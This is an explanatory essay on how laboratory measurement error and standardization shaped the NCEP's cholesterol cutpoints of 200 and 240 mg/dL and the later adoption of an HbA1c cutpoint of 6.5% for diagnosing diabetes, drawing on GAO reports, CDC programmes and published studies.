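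The panel therefore had to choose its numbers by judgement. A lower cutpoint means treating more people who would have heart attacks, but also more who never would. Garber and colleagues estimated that if all elderly Americans followed the NCEP's advice, 47 to 57% of them would be on a diet or drugs, at a cost of $2.9 billion to $14.3 billion in 1995.

They also doubted that the evidence covered these patients. Almost all the studies of elderly men they reviewed had found no link between cholesterol and new heart disease, although studies of elderly women had found one. The panel nonetheless applied the same numbers to all adults from the age of 20 and advised them all to be tested every five years. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *High Blood Cholesterol and Other Lipid Abnormalities* (1996) recommended periodic screening for a narrower group, men aged 35 to 65 and women aged 45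 to 65.

### Evidence on a single scale

The researchers who gathered this evidence used laboratories that agreed with one another, which most doctors did not have. Myers, Kimberly and colleagues (2000) report in *A Reference Method Laboratory Network for Cholesterol* that all of these laboratories were traceable to CDC's Abell-Kendall method. They put the gap between Abell-Kendall and mass spectrometry, the *definitive method* at the top of the chain of comparisons, at 1.5%, a little less than Miida's 2%, and regard it as harmless in practice because it is small and hardly varies. It would do harm only if some laboratories followed one scale and some the other. A laboratory that matched the definitive method perfectly would be 1.5% low by Abell-Kendall, which is half of the NCEP's 3% allowance for bias, before making any error of its own.

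### How far laboratories disagreed

The longest record of agreement between routine laboratories comes from surveys that send the same material to many laboratories and compare the results. GAO gives the between-laboratory CV for total cholesterol from 1949 to 1990. The other two columns below show what each CV would mean for a specimen with a true value of 220 mg/dL, the middle of the borderline category, assuming results follow a bell curve centred on that value.

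| Year | Between-laboratory CV | Range of 95% of results (mg/dL) | Laboratories reading below 200, or 240 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 23.7% | 118–322 | 70% |
| 1969 | 18.5% | 140–300 | 62% |
| 1980 | 11.1% | 172–268 | 41% |
| 1983 | 6.4% | 192–248 | 16% |
| 1986 | 6.2% | 193–247 | 14% |
| 1990 | 5.5–7.2% | 196–244 to 189–251 | 10–21% |

In 1969, three in five laboratories would have put this specimen in the wrong category, and a national cutpoint would have been close to meaningless. By 1986, the share had fallen to one in seven. Nearly all of the improvement came before 1983, two years before the NCEP existed and four years before it set its cutpoints, and the figures stopped falling after that.

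The remaining disagreement was mostly bias. Laboratories that measured one material repeatedly over a long period had an average CV of 3.5% in 1985, which reflects their own scatter. Since independent errors combine by the sum of squares, the part that came from differences between laboratories was roughly

√(6.2² − 3.5²) ≈ 5.1%

If laboratories' biases were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 5.1%, only about 44% of laboratories would have been within the 3% bias that the NCEP later allowed.

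The National Cholesterol Education Program (NCEP) had convened its Laboratory Standardization Panel to look into laboratories' cholesterol measurements while the Adult Treatment Panel was still deliberating. Newspapers and magazines had criticised cholesterol testing in 1987. The laboratory panel's first report, *Current status of blood cholesterol measurement in clinical laboratories*, is dated January 1988, the month a medical journal published the cutpoints. GAO quotes the report's conclusion that "considerable inaccuracy in cholesterol testing exists".

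The panel set two goals for the accuracy of a single result. It was to fall within 14.2% of the true value from 1988, and within 8.9%, the total error limit derived earlier, from 1992. With a between-laboratory CV of 6.2% and no overall bias, about 98% of results would already have met the first goal and about 85% the second. For 95% to meet the second goal, the CV had to fall to about 4.5%, and the figures for 1990 were still well above that.

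It is uncertain how well these surveys represent ordinary testing, and there are errors in both directions. The main survey, run by the College of American Pathologists, had 12,000 subscribers, and smaller laboratories generally did not take part. By October 1993, more than 154,000 laboratories of all kinds had registered with the federal government, 59% of them in doctors' offices. Many of these did not measure cholesterol, but nobody knew how many did, or how well. GAO concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the country was meeting the 1992 goal.

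However, the surveys used processed material, often freeze-dried, which many analysers measure differently from fresh blood. This *matrix effect* makes laboratories appear to disagree more than they do on patients' samples. When the College and CDC sent out fresh-frozen serum, some 900 results had a CV of 4.6%, which almost met the 1992 goal. Health officials who read GAO's draft likewise thought it made the national picture look worse than it was. But the laboratories in that study were mainly in hospitals. Even in the hospital system for military veterans, whose laboratories belonged to a standardization programme run with CDC, only 63% had a bias of 3% or less.

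### Certification at the cutpoints

Fresh blood avoids matrix effects, so the best way to check a laboratory's accuracy is to split patients' samples with a laboratory that runs the Abell-Kendall method. CDC could not do this for the whole country. But thousands of laboratories used equipment from a limited number of manufacturers, Myers and colleagues explain, so correcting a manufacturer's calibration would correct the results of every customer who used the system properly. In 1989 CDC recruited nine American laboratories, trained them to copy its method exactly and offered their services to manufacturers and to any clinical laboratory that wanted them.

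The member laboratories matched CDC closely. From 1993 each had to stay within 1% of CDC's values, and between late 1995 and early 2000 the network's average bias was 0.01%. A reference laboratory's bias matters most here because it passes to every system the laboratory certifies.

CDC's certification protocol checks a clinical laboratory's accuracy at the two cutpoints. The laboratory sends at least two specimens between 100 and 200 mg/dL, two between 200 and 240, and two above 240. The reference laboratory does not begin measuring them until it has received the applicant's results. It then fits a straight line to the paired results and calculates the bias at exactly 200 and 240. The network adds 0.3% to the 3% limit on bias at each cutpoint to allow for the reference laboratory's own error.

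Suppose that a laboratory's results follow the line

reading = 12 + 0.95 × true value

The laboratory reports 126 mg/dL when the true value is 120, which is 5% too high. It reports 202 when the true value is 200, a bias of 1%, and is exactly right at 240. Such a laboratory can pass, although the protocol also limits the average bias over all specimens to 3%. Its largest errors are at low levels, where they would not change anybody's category.

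The first results of certification suggest that many laboratories were not ready. In 1991, 170 laboratories applied and 58% passed. A year later, 167 applied and 79% passed. This rise does not measure national progress, because the laboratories were volunteers, presumably more confident than most, and those that failed could apply again. CDC officials estimated that 95% of the most common types of instrument had met the standard by about 1994, but they warned that this showed only what the instruments could achieve, which might differ from their daily performance in a particular laboratory. CDC also cites a national health objective for at least 90% of clinical laboratories to meet the accuracy standard by 2000.

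### Did the cutpoints come too early?

The NCEP released the cutpoints in 1987, reported on the state of laboratories in January 1988, gained a network for correcting them in 1989 and set 1992 as the date for good agreement. According to Myers and colleagues, publicity about cholesterol increased interest in testing and brought unprecedented national attention to clinical laboratories, which led to the laboratories' first specific targets for bias and imprecision. The laboratory panel also asked every laboratory to adopt the new cutpoints, which would have replaced printed ranges like the one in Los Angeles.

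Work on a national reference system for cholesterol began in 1977, and the between-laboratory CV fell by almost three quarters before the NCEP was founded, so the cutpoints cannot have caused most of the improvement. They did give laboratories a reason to reduce bias at 200 and 240 mg/dL, and a limit for that bias. A laboratory could no longer compensate for a steady bias by using its own normal range.

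One might object that the NCEP should have waited, since cutpoints are of little use until laboratories agree. This is a reasonable objection for patients near a cutpoint. In 1986, a specimen at 220 mg/dL, midway between the two cutpoints, had about a 14% chance of being misclassified. The chance would still have been about 5% in laboratories that only just met the 1992 goal. Specimens closer to 200 or 240 were at greater risk. Some of the people wrongly labelled high could have been put on drugs for life.

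But waiting also had a drawback, because doctors had no better rule to use in the meantime. Their cutpoints for high cholesterol varied more than most laboratories' measurements of the same patient. If a laboratory reads 10% high, its effective cutpoint is 240/1.1, or about 218 mg/dL, and if it reads 10% low, 240/0.9, or about 267. Both are closer to 240 than the 300 mg/dL that nearly half of the New Hampshire doctors were using, even before counting any error in their laboratories' results.

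The 200 and 240 mg/dL cutpoints were therefore of some use before standardization. When the NCEP issued them, laboratories like those in the surveys could already use them to separate a patient at 190 from one at 270, which laboratories could not have done reliably in 1969. Sorting patients consistently within 10 or 20 mg/dL of a cutpoint required control of bias. In 1987 the country had a reference method for that, but no practical way to connect most laboratories to it.

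### Total cholesterol in the 2026 guideline

The current American guideline, published in March 2026, has doctors rely on LDL and calculated risk rather than on 200 and 240. It replaces a 2018 guideline on "blood cholesterol", according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia* (2026). The new title refers to *dyslipidemia*, an unhealthy level of any blood fat. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) attributes the new name to growing evidence that particles other than LDL also contribute to artery disease.

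The risk calculation uses the PREVENT equations and covers both 10 and 30 years. A scan for calcium in the heart's arteries can help when it remains uncertain whether to treat someone at borderline or intermediate risk. Consultant360's *ACC/AHA Issue 2026 Cholesterol Guideline With Lower LDL Targets, Expanded Risk Assessment* lists the treatment goals as LDL levels below 100, 70 or 55 mg/dL, with lower goals for patients at higher risk. For some young adults, an LDL level of 160 mg/dL or more is in itself a reason to consider drugs early, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026).

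Total cholesterol survives as an input to these equations and also to LDL itself, which many laboratories still calculate instead of measuring directly. The traditional formula, in mg/dL, is

LDL = total cholesterol − HDL − (triglycerides / 5)

where triglycerides are another blood fat. Take a patient with a total cholesterol of 138 mg/dL, an HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 100. The LDL is 138 − 50 − 20, or 68, which meets a goal of less than 70. If the laboratory's total cholesterol runs 3% high, within the NCEP's old allowance, the total becomes 142 and the calculated LDL becomes 72, which misses the goal. The subtraction leaves the whole error of 4 mg/dL in a much smaller number, so a bias of 3% in total cholesterol has become one of 6% in LDL.

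## How many people were put in the wrong cholesterol category?

In the 1980s an employee health service in Tennessee screened 117 state workers, and a commercial laboratory reported that 86 of them (74%) had cholesterol above its reference range. Researchers calculated that the number should have been 29, about a third as many. *Effect of laboratory error on the identification of persons with hypercholesterolemia* (1988) attributes the excess partly to the reference range and partly to bias in the laboratory's measurements. When the researchers replaced the range with the Lipid Research Clinics' limits for each worker's age and sex, the number classified as having high cholesterol fell to 55.

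They then split samples between the commercial laboratory and a university laboratory. The commercial results averaged 12.4 mg/dL higher, a bias of about 5 or 6%. Correcting for this bias reduced the number with raised cholesterol from 55 to 41 and more than halved the number at high risk, from 31 to 15.

The two laboratories' results had a correlation of 0.99, which shows that they rose and fell together but not that they agreed. Adding 12 mg/dL to every result from one laboratory would leave the correlation unchanged. The study also has limits, since it covered only one laboratory and a small group of volunteers, its test statistic implies only about 25 split samples, and the correction treats the university laboratory's results as correct.

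### Thirty-seven instrument groups with an average bias near zero

The study in which the College of American Pathologists and CDC sent out fresh-frozen serum was much larger. According to GAO, they had 997 selected laboratories measure both this serum and a freeze-dried control sample, and sorted the laboratories into 37 groups by instrument and reagents (the chemicals used in the test). The average bias on the fresh-frozen serum was only 0.1%, but the groups' biases ranged from +6.3% to −5.6%.

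The table shows seven of the groups. Its last column applies each bias to the illustrative population used earlier, in which 20.2% of people truly have a level of 240 mg/dL or more.

| Instrument group | Laboratories | Bias | Share labelled high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM Perspective | 18 | +6.3% | 31.0% |
| Roche Cobas Mira | 29 | +4.7% | 28.2% |
| BMD 736, 737 | 51 | +1.8% | 23.2% |
| Abbott Spectrum | 40 | +0.1% | 20.4% |
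| Beckman Astra | 52 | −3.2% | 15.3% |
| Kodak Ektachem 400, 700 | 39 | −4.9% | 13.0% |
| Electronucleonics Gemini | 11 | −5.6% | 12.1% |

Laboratories in the top group would label about two and a half times as many people high as those in the bottom group. This difference doesn't show up in the average bias because positive and negative biases cancel. When the 37 groups are weighted by their number of laboratories (748 in total), the average bias is 0.07%, in line with the published 0.1%. The average is 2.3% if the signs are ignored.

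Each patient's result comes from one laboratory, so opposite errors at other laboratories don't correct it. If all 748 laboratories tested equal numbers of people from the illustrative population, these biases alone would put about 8% of people in the wrong category, counting errors at both 200 and 240 mg/dL. Yet about 20.5% of people would be labelled high, which is almost exactly the correct share, so a national survey of cholesterol results could look accurate despite these errors.

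GAO quotes the researchers as finding that 13 methods, or 41%, exceeded the NCEP's 3% limit for bias, but 13 out of 37 is 35%. Thirteen groups in GAO's table do have a bias above 3%, and two more are at exactly 3.0%. The 41% may come from including those two, which makes 15 groups. The 13 groups over the limit contained 229 laboratories, or 31% of those in the table.

The comparison probably understates the problem because the researchers left out laboratories with a bias of 25% or more on any sample, or with very large scatter.

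The mean bias of a home test kit, the AccuMeter, was misleading in the same way. It was within 3% when 100 patients' results were compared with those of a standardized laboratory, but the average size of the errors, regardless of direction, was 5.7% for finger-prick blood and 5.2% for blood from a vein. Between 18% and 20% of samples were outside the 8.9% limit for total error. The Food and Drug Administration still allowed the kit to be sold, because the law required only that it be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

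### Desk-top analysers

Doctors' offices and health fairs often used small desk-top analysers. Kaufman and colleagues tested five of them in 1990 under tightly controlled conditions, and GAO reports how often each put a specimen in the wrong one of the three categories:

| Analyser | Bias at 240 mg/dL | CV | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak Ektachem DT-60 | +1.4% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Abbott Vision | +0.8% | 2.0% | 6% |
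| Reflotron | +5.2% | 13.3% | 17% |
| Seralyzer | +9.7% | 10.2% | 25% |
| DuPont Analyst | +10.4% | 2.6% | 26% |

The Analyst had the highest misclassification rate, even though its results were consistent, with a CV within the NCEP's limit. The Reflotron's rate of 17% looks low, because its CV of 13.3% would by itself put about a third of the illustrative population in the wrong category. The patients in this study may have had levels further from the cutpoints than that population.

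*Total error assessment of five methods for cholesterol screening* (1993) compared five devices, three of them also in the 1990 study, on different types of blood sample. None of the devices met the NCEP's limits for both bias and scatter. The study counted a result as wrong if it put a person in the "desirable" group instead of the group that should see a doctor, or the reverse.

Errors depended heavily on the type of sample. The Vision's average bias was 4.0% on blood from a vein and 8.4% on finger-prick blood, which public screenings often used, and its false positives rose from 5.7% to 18.3% of results. The Reflotron read 0.8% low on average on blood from a vein, with 3.1% false positives and 7.1% false negatives. On finger-prick blood it read 4.1% high, with 14.1% false positives and 2.2% false negatives.

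The other two devices did far worse. With finger-prick blood, the QuickRead read 18.4% high on average, which effectively lowers a cutpoint of 200 mg/dL to about 169, and 37.5% of its results were false positives. The Liposcan gave false negatives in 36.8% of finger-prick results and 47.5% of results from vein blood. GAO's summary gives a range for "some devices" from 17%, the Reflotron's rate in the 1990 study, to "nearly 50 percent", which is the Liposcan's 47.5%. The range leaves out the better devices, which misclassified 5 or 6%.

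Other evaluations also found large differences between devices. McKenney and colleagues tested the Vision and the DT-60 in *An Evaluation of 2 Compact Analyzers Used for Lipid Analysis* and judged that both classified patients satisfactorily. In *Eight compact analysis systems evaluated for measuring total cholesterol*, three of the systems had more than 95% of results within the 8.9% limit with every batch of reagents. The performance of the Vision, the Reflotron and the L-D-X depended on the batch or the type of sample. Where the batch mattered, a clinic that had carefully checked its machine could still introduce a new bias by changing to another batch.

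### At shopping malls and health fairs

Public screenings added problems that a laboratory test of the device would miss, such as poorly trained operators, frequent moves and changes in temperature. NEJM Clinician's *Portable cholesterol screening often inaccurate* (1990) summarises a study that compared 417 finger-prick results from four screening organisations with a reference laboratory's results on blood from a vein. One organisation had every result within 8.9% of the laboratory's. At the other three, 67% to 89% of results were that close.

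The wrong results in this study were mostly too low, but finger-prick readings on most of the devices in the 1993 comparison were too high. No general correction, such as subtracting a few per cent from every screening result, could have fixed both.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Recommendations Regarding Public Screening for Measuring Blood Cholesterol* (1995) accepted that some misclassification was "inevitable" even with good quality control. It advised screeners to measure control samples near 200 and 240 mg/dL at the start and end of each day and after every 20 people, and to take a machine out of service if it failed twice in a row. The Institute estimated that these checks would cost about 10% as much as the tests.

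Small devices can still have large biases. *Analytical Agreement and Diagnostic Performance of a Commercial Point-of-Care Lipid Testing System* reports that one current system reads total cholesterol 8.3% high and HDL 6.2% low, and cites an earlier evaluation that found a total cholesterol bias of 19%. The current system's two errors both raise a patient's calculated risk, which increases with total cholesterol and decreases with HDL.

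### Was the national picture better than this?

Officials from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) thought that GAO's draft understated laboratories' accuracy, and some evidence supported their view. *Factors related to accuracy* (1991) found that doctors' office laboratories compared favourably with reference laboratories overall. When the College and CDC researchers corrected their 37 groups' results for matrix effects, 92 to 93% were within the 8.9% limit.

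However, matrix effects can hide a bias as well as exaggerate one. In a study of 112 veterans' hospital laboratories, the control material made Kodak Ektachem analysers read 4.4% higher than they would have on fresh serum. The Ektachem group in the College's study read 4.9% low on fresh-frozen serum. If the same matrix effect applied there, a survey using the processed material would have shown a bias of only about −0.5%, while patients' results were almost 5% low.

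HHS was probably right about hospital laboratories, but the less reliable machines were most likely to be in doctors' offices and at public screenings, which the large surveys hardly covered. GAO's worst figures are for particular devices, and nobody knew how many people each device had tested.

### Were the programme's goals strict enough?

A laboratory could also meet every NCEP goal and still misclassify people. Caudill, Cooper and colleagues (1998) calculated the probability of a correct classification for laboratories with different amounts of bias and scatter, taking into account day-to-day changes in the patient's own level (*Assessment of current National Cholesterol Education Program guidelines for total cholesterol, triglyceride, HDL and LDL measurements*). The probability was above 0.90 for laboratories that met the goals and ran at least four control samples with each batch, and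 they concluded that the goals were adequate.

This conclusion depends on how Caudill and colleagues defined misclassification, which included only patients whose true level was "desirable" and reported level "high", or the reverse. A patient with a true level of 199 mg/dL and a reading of 239 would count as correctly classified.

If a laboratory with a bias of +3% and a CV of 3% tested that patient, and biological variation was 6.1%, readings would centre on 205 mg/dL with a standard deviation of about 14. The chance of a reading of 240 or more, which Caudill and colleagues define as an error, is about 0.6%. The chance of a reading of 200 or more, which moves the patient out of the "desirable" category, is about 64%. The goals protected people well against crossing the whole borderline category, but much less well against crossing one cutpoint.

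Twenty-five years later, *Reducing Lipid Panel Error Allowances to Improve the Accuracy of Cardiovascular Risk* came to the opposite conclusion. The researchers used lipid results to sort 8,506 people from NHANES, the US national health survey, into the four risk groups of the 2018 guideline. They then added the most bias and scatter that the NCEP's limits allow, along with biological variation, and sorted everyone again. Up to 10% of people changed group, which the researchers call unacceptable.

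The two studies differ more in which errors they treat as important than in their numbers. A probability of 0.90 still allows up to one error in ten, and the later study counted any change of group. Its groups are also closer to those used in current practice. But the 10% is an upper figure for laboratories with the largest error allowed, and some of it comes from biological variation.

Tighter limits helped only a little in the simulation. Cutting the allowed proportional bias by one percentage point and holding scatter at 3% for every test reduced misclassification by up to 10%. If that means a tenth fewer errors, about nine people in 100 would still have been in the wrong group.

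Many laboratories now do better than the limits require. According to ADLM, most total cholesterol assays meet the NCEP's total error goal on fresh-frozen samples. In its 2012 survey, CAP found that most assays had a total error of 3 to 6%, and none was below 3%. It calculated that an assay with a 1% bias and a 1% CV would misclassify 4% of people at the 200 and 240 cutpoints, and that an assay with 2% for both would misclassify 9%.

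### What happened to people in the wrong category

A false positive at a public screening usually led to another test. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute advised anyone with a reading of 240 mg/dL or more to see a doctor within two months. In well-run programmes, between half and two-thirds of these people did so, and most of those had their cholesterol measured again. The second test could reveal the mistake unless the doctor's laboratory had the same bias as the screening machine.

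A false negative could last much longer, because the Institute advised people with a total below 200 mg/dL and an acceptable HDL to come back in five years. Someone with a true level of 215 and two other risk factors should have seen a doctor within two months, but could get a reading of 195 and go home reassured. Irwig and colleagues were particularly concerned about people whose screening result was wrongly below 200. The Institute worried most about people who already had heart disease, and advised against screening them because a fairly low reading might falsely reassure them.

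In a doctor's office, a biased machine could bring a patient closer to drug treatment. The DuPont Analyst in the 1990 study read total cholesterol 10.4% high and HDL 10.4% low. Suppose a patient had a true total of 240 mg/dL, an HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 140. The formula for LDL gives

240 − 50 − 28 = 162 mg/dL

while the Analyst's readings, with triglycerides 3.6% high, would give

265 − 45 − 29 = 191 mg/dL

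Under the 1993 guidelines, a patient with fewer than two risk factors started a diet at an LDL of 160 and became a candidate for drugs at 190. This patient needed dietary advice, but the machine's readings would also have been high enough to justify a prescription. Trying diet first, as the guidelines advised, might have lowered the reading, but a second test on the same machine would have had the same bias.

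GAO estimated that 52 million American adults were candidates for a diet and that 12.7 million of them might need drugs. It did not estimate how many were in those groups because of laboratory error. Its draft had recommended assessing whether variable measurements were leading to misclassification, but HHS objected that information on misclassification already existed and that more work would only define the problem further. GAO dropped the recommendation, citing studies already under way at NIH and CDC.

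The studies above counted or simulated wrong results. They did not follow patients to see whether those in the wrong category had more heart attacks or took drugs they did not need. Hoerger, Wittenborn and Young (2011), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Lipid Standardization in the United States*, had to estimate the health benefit of better measurement indirectly. They started from an earlier estimate that lower cholesterol and statins had saved 1.35 million years of life in 2000, and asked four experts what share of the fall in cholesterol was due to CDC's standardization programmes.

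The experts' answers ranged from 2 or 3% to more than 50%, with a median of 5%. At $113,000 per year of life, a 5% share is worth $7.6 billion a year, while the programmes cost $1.7 million. Even a share of 0.01% would have covered that cost several times over. These figures strongly support paying for standardization, but they do not measure how many people were harmed by being put in the wrong cholesterol category. Hoerger and colleagues also credit the programmes with supporting the research behind the cutpoints and treatments, so even an exact figure for their benefit would include much more than preventing misclassification.

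## Why was HbA1c refused for diagnosis in 1997 and accepted in 2009?

The NCEP published its cholesterol cutpoints of 200 and 240 mg/dL while laboratories still disagreed. Diabetes experts, by contrast, refused to set a diagnostic cutpoint for HbA1c in 1997 and recommended 6.5% only in 2009, when nearly all American laboratories used standardized methods. They gave standardization as one reason for the change. It can't have been the only reason, because a committee refused HbA1c again in 2003, after most American methods had been standardized.

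### Two refusals

Until 2009, doctors diagnosed diabetes by measuring glucose in blood plasma, either after a fast of at least eight hours or two hours after the patient drank 75 g of glucose in solution. The American criteria of 1979 put the cutpoints at 140 mg/dL for the fasting test and 200 mg/dL for the two-hour test. The experts who chose them looked at the distribution of glucose levels and at the levels that tended to precede obvious symptoms. They found no clear division between people with and without diabetes, and called their decision "arbitrary".

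The *Report of the Expert Committee on the Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes Mellitus* (1997) looked instead for the level at which retinopathy starts to become common. Retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it is fairly specific to diabetes. The *International Expert Committee Report on the Role of the A1C Assay* (2009), which calls HbA1c "A1C", describes the evidence, which came from surveys of 1,018 Egyptians, 960 Pima Indians (a people with a high rate of diabetes) and 2,821 Americans. Each survey included eye examinations and measurements of fasting glucose, two-hour glucose and HbA1c.

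The committee divided each population into ten equal groups by their results on each of the three tests. Within a population, retinopathy began to increase in the same tenth whichever test was used. The fasting cutpoint of 140 mg/dL was well above the level at which retinopathy began to increase, so the committee lowered it to 126.

By this evidence, HbA1c tracked eye damage as well as glucose did, yet the committee advised against using it for diagnosis, partly because assays were not standardized. These positions are compatible because dividing people into tenths only requires ranking them, and if one laboratory measures everyone in a survey, a steady bias leaves the ranking unchanged. But a doctor elsewhere needs the number itself, and the same number might mean something different on another laboratory's assay.

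Colman, Goodall and colleagues (1997) counted about 20 methods of measuring glycohaemoglobin, based on four main techniques, in *Glycohaemoglobin*, an Australian consensus statement published in the month of the refusal. The differences between the methods went beyond ordinary bias. They measured different products of glucose and haemoglobin and reported them in different units, so no single cutpoint could have applied to them all. Colman and colleagues expected standardization within one to three years.

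The American committee reconsidered the question in *Follow-up Report on the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (Genuth, Alberti and colleagues, 2003). It accepted that the NGSP had standardized the vast majority of assays used in the United States, but still found that HbA1c had "disadvantages" for diagnosis and kept the 1997 recommendation.

WHO also refused to accept HbA1c for diagnosis, for a reason closer to the original one. A consultation it held with the International Diabetes Federation in 2005 decided that the difficulty of measuring HbA1c accurately outweighed its convenience. This does not conflict with the American acceptance of standardized assays, because WHO was advising every country, including many where standardization had barely begun.

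### What the NGSP had changed

In 1993, a professional body for clinical chemistry began aligning American HbA1c methods with the DCCT's results, and the *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* date the completion of this work to 1996. Laboratories took longer to adopt the aligned methods. In 1999, 66 of the 145 medical centres in the American veterans' health system used only NGSP-standardized methods, according to *Patient complexity in quality comparisons for glycemic control*. By 2008, more than 99% of American laboratories that measured HbA1c used certified methods.

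The NGSP certifies manufacturers' methods, and the College of American Pathologists checks individual laboratories by sending them samples whose values the NGSP has assigned. Randie Little, the NGSP's network coordinator, told a 2011 meeting of the Diabetes Mellitus Interagency Coordinating Committee, a US federal body, that accuracy and consistency in these surveys had improved dramatically since 1993. By then, a result had to be within 7% of the assigned value to pass, and more than 90% of laboratories passed. If results followed a bell curve around the assigned value, that pass rate would imply a between-laboratory CV of about 4% or less.

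A 7% limit is still wide for diagnosis. At a true value of 6.5%, it allows any result between about 6.0% and 7.0%. The 2007 limits for certifying a method were wider still, requiring 95% of differences from the reference to fall within 0.85 percentage points, or between about 5.7% and 7.3% for the same sample. By then, however, the NGSP had achieved a common scale. A result of 6.5% (48 mmol/mol in IFCC units) now referred to the same quantity as 6.5% in the DCCT, apart from a laboratory's remaining error.

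### From a proposal to a criterion

In 2008 a panel of six American specialists proposed using HbA1c to diagnose diabetes. The panel argued in *A New Look at Screening and Diagnosing Diabetes Mellitus* (Saudek, Herman and colleagues, 2008) that the test was now well standardized and that the existing criteria left too many people undiagnosed. About 30% of Americans with diabetes did not know they had it, and by one estimate the average delay before diagnosis was seven years. Metrika, which made HbA1c testing equipment, paid for the panel's meeting, but the panel stated that its deliberations were independent of the company.

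The panel was more cautious than later committees about results just above the cutpoint. A second HbA1c test could confirm a first result of 7.0% or more. A result between 6.5% and 6.9% needed a glucose test, mainly because something other than glucose, such as an unusual form of haemoglobin, might have raised it slightly. This rule also gives some protection against laboratory bias, because a glucose assay does not share the HbA1c machine's error, although the panel did not propose the rule for that reason.

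In July 2009, the International Expert Committee, whose members came from the American, European and international diabetes associations, recommended a cutpoint of 6.5%, confirmed by a repeat test. Kilpatrick notes in *HbA1c for diabetes diagnosis* that under this proposal doctors would usually diagnose type 2 diabetes, the most common form, without measuring glucose.

The American Diabetes Association adopted the cutpoint in January 2010, in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes Mellitus* (2010). The criterion also requires a laboratory method that is "NGSP certified and standardized to the DCCT assay". The Association explained that earlier committees had refused HbA1c partly for lack of standardization, and that assays were now "highly standardized". It judged the small devices used in doctors' offices too inaccurate for diagnosis.

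However, the Association kept the glucose criteria alongside HbA1c. If only one of a patient's HbA1c and fasting glucose results is above its cutpoint, the doctor repeats that test, and a second high result confirms the diagnosis. One specialist quoted by MDedge regretted the decision to keep both criteria, because a person could now have diabetes by one test and not by another.

In 2011 WHO accepted HbA1c for diagnosis, provided that laboratories had stringent quality assurance, their assays were aligned with the international reference values, and the patient had no condition that prevented accurate measurement. WHO rated the evidence as moderate and left each country to decide whether HbA1c suited its circumstances. It also said that in many countries the assay was not yet standardized well enough for a universal recommendation. Most low- and middle-income countries could not afford the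 assay.

These endorsements were less independent than they look. WHO's experts met in March 2009, before the International Expert Committee's report appeared, and both groups relied on the same unpublished analysis of retinopathy. Stephen Colagiuri, who had supplied the analysis, was one of WHO's experts. So was David Nathan, who chaired the International Expert Committee.

Nathan and Saudek belonged to the committee that rejected HbA1c in 2003, as did at least six others among WHO's 2009 experts, so a change of personnel does not explain the change of decision.

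Other American agencies still doubted the test. In 2010 the veterans' health system required two HbA1c results of 7% or more, or one of 6.5% confirmed by fasting glucose, close to the rule Saudek's panel had proposed. Leonard Pogach, who directed its diabetes programme, said the main reason was variation in HbA1c results, which the Association's criteria did not allow for. Staff at Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, thought the test too imprecise for diagnosis even in the best laboratories.

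### Where 6.5% came from

The main evidence was DETECT-2, which pooled surveys covering about 28,000 people in nine countries, including the three surveys from 1997. In each survey, graders had assessed retinopathy from photographs of the eye. The analysts grouped people by HbA1c in steps of 0.5 percentage points and looked for the group at which the prevalence of retinopathy began to rise.

The rate of "any" retinopathy, which includes minor changes that high blood pressure can also cause, began to rise at an HbA1c of 6.5%. So did the rate of moderate retinopathy, which is more specific to diabetes. Of the roughly 20,000 people with lower values, almost none had moderate retinopathy.

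The International Expert Committee also cites a calculation of the HbA1c value that best separates people with moderate retinopathy from everyone else, and reports the result as 6.5%. WHO's table, which cites the analysis as a forthcoming paper, gives 6.3% from the same kind of calculation and a range of 6.4% to 6.8% from inspection of equal-sized groups. So 6.5% is a reasonable reading of DETECT-2, but the data would also have supported a slightly higher or lower number.

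The steps of 0.5 points are wide compared with the bias of a good assay, since a bias of 3% is about 0.2 points at the cutpoint. An analysis in such steps cannot show whether retinopathy begins to rise at 6.5% or 6.7%, and a laboratory with a bias of −3% is in effect using 6.7% as its cutpoint.

A bias of this size matters little for judging a single patient's risk of eye damage, since nobody knows the right cutpoint to within 0.2 points. But because bias differs between laboratories, it can give two patients with the same true HbA1c different diagnoses. An error in the cutpoint itself would not do this. If the best value were really 6.7%, all doctors using 6.5% would make the same mistake, and the two patients would still get the same diagnosis. Only standardization could make 6.5% mean the same thing in every laboratory.

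Earlier studies had disagreed by much more than one step about the level at which retinopathy became more common. The table shows some of the values WHO collected, with the equivalent for fasting glucose converted to mg/dL.

| Population | HbA1c | Fasting glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan (Hisayama) | 5.8% | 117 |
| Australia | 6.1% | 128 |
| United States | 6.2% | 121 |
| DETECT-2 (pooled) | 6.3% | 117 |
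| Pima Indians | 7.0% | 130 |
| Egypt | 7.6% | 119 |

The HbA1c values differ by up to 1.8 points, more than the gap between the average American adult's HbA1c and the diabetes cutpoint. Unstandardized assays may account for part of this, since the Pima and Egyptian studies appeared in 1994 and 1997. The glucose values are closer together, which would be expected if glucose assays agreed better at the time. But the studies also used different statistical methods, which can affect the results. A second analysis of the Australian data raised the fasting glucose value from 128 to 153 mg/dL but barely changed the HbA1c value.

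Saudek's panel had reached 6.5% by a different route. It took the average HbA1c of American adults, 5.17%, and added three standard deviations of 0.45 points, which gives 6.52%. This resembles the way laboratories set reference ranges, and on its own it shows only that such a value is unusual. The panel then checked what various cutpoints would do in two rounds of the US national survey, taking fasting glucose as the correct answer:

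| HbA1c cutpoint | Share of people with diabetes found | Share of people without diabetes correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 83–89% | 80–84% |
| 6.1% | 63–67% | 97–98% |
| 6.5% | 43–44% | 99.6% |
| 7.0% | 25–28% | 99.9% |

A cutpoint of 6.5% produces very few false diagnoses, but it misses more than half of the people whose fasting glucose is in the diabetic range. The panel thought this acceptable for diagnosis and proposed a lower value, above 6.0%, for deciding whom to test further. It described precise cutpoints as "inevitably arbitrary".

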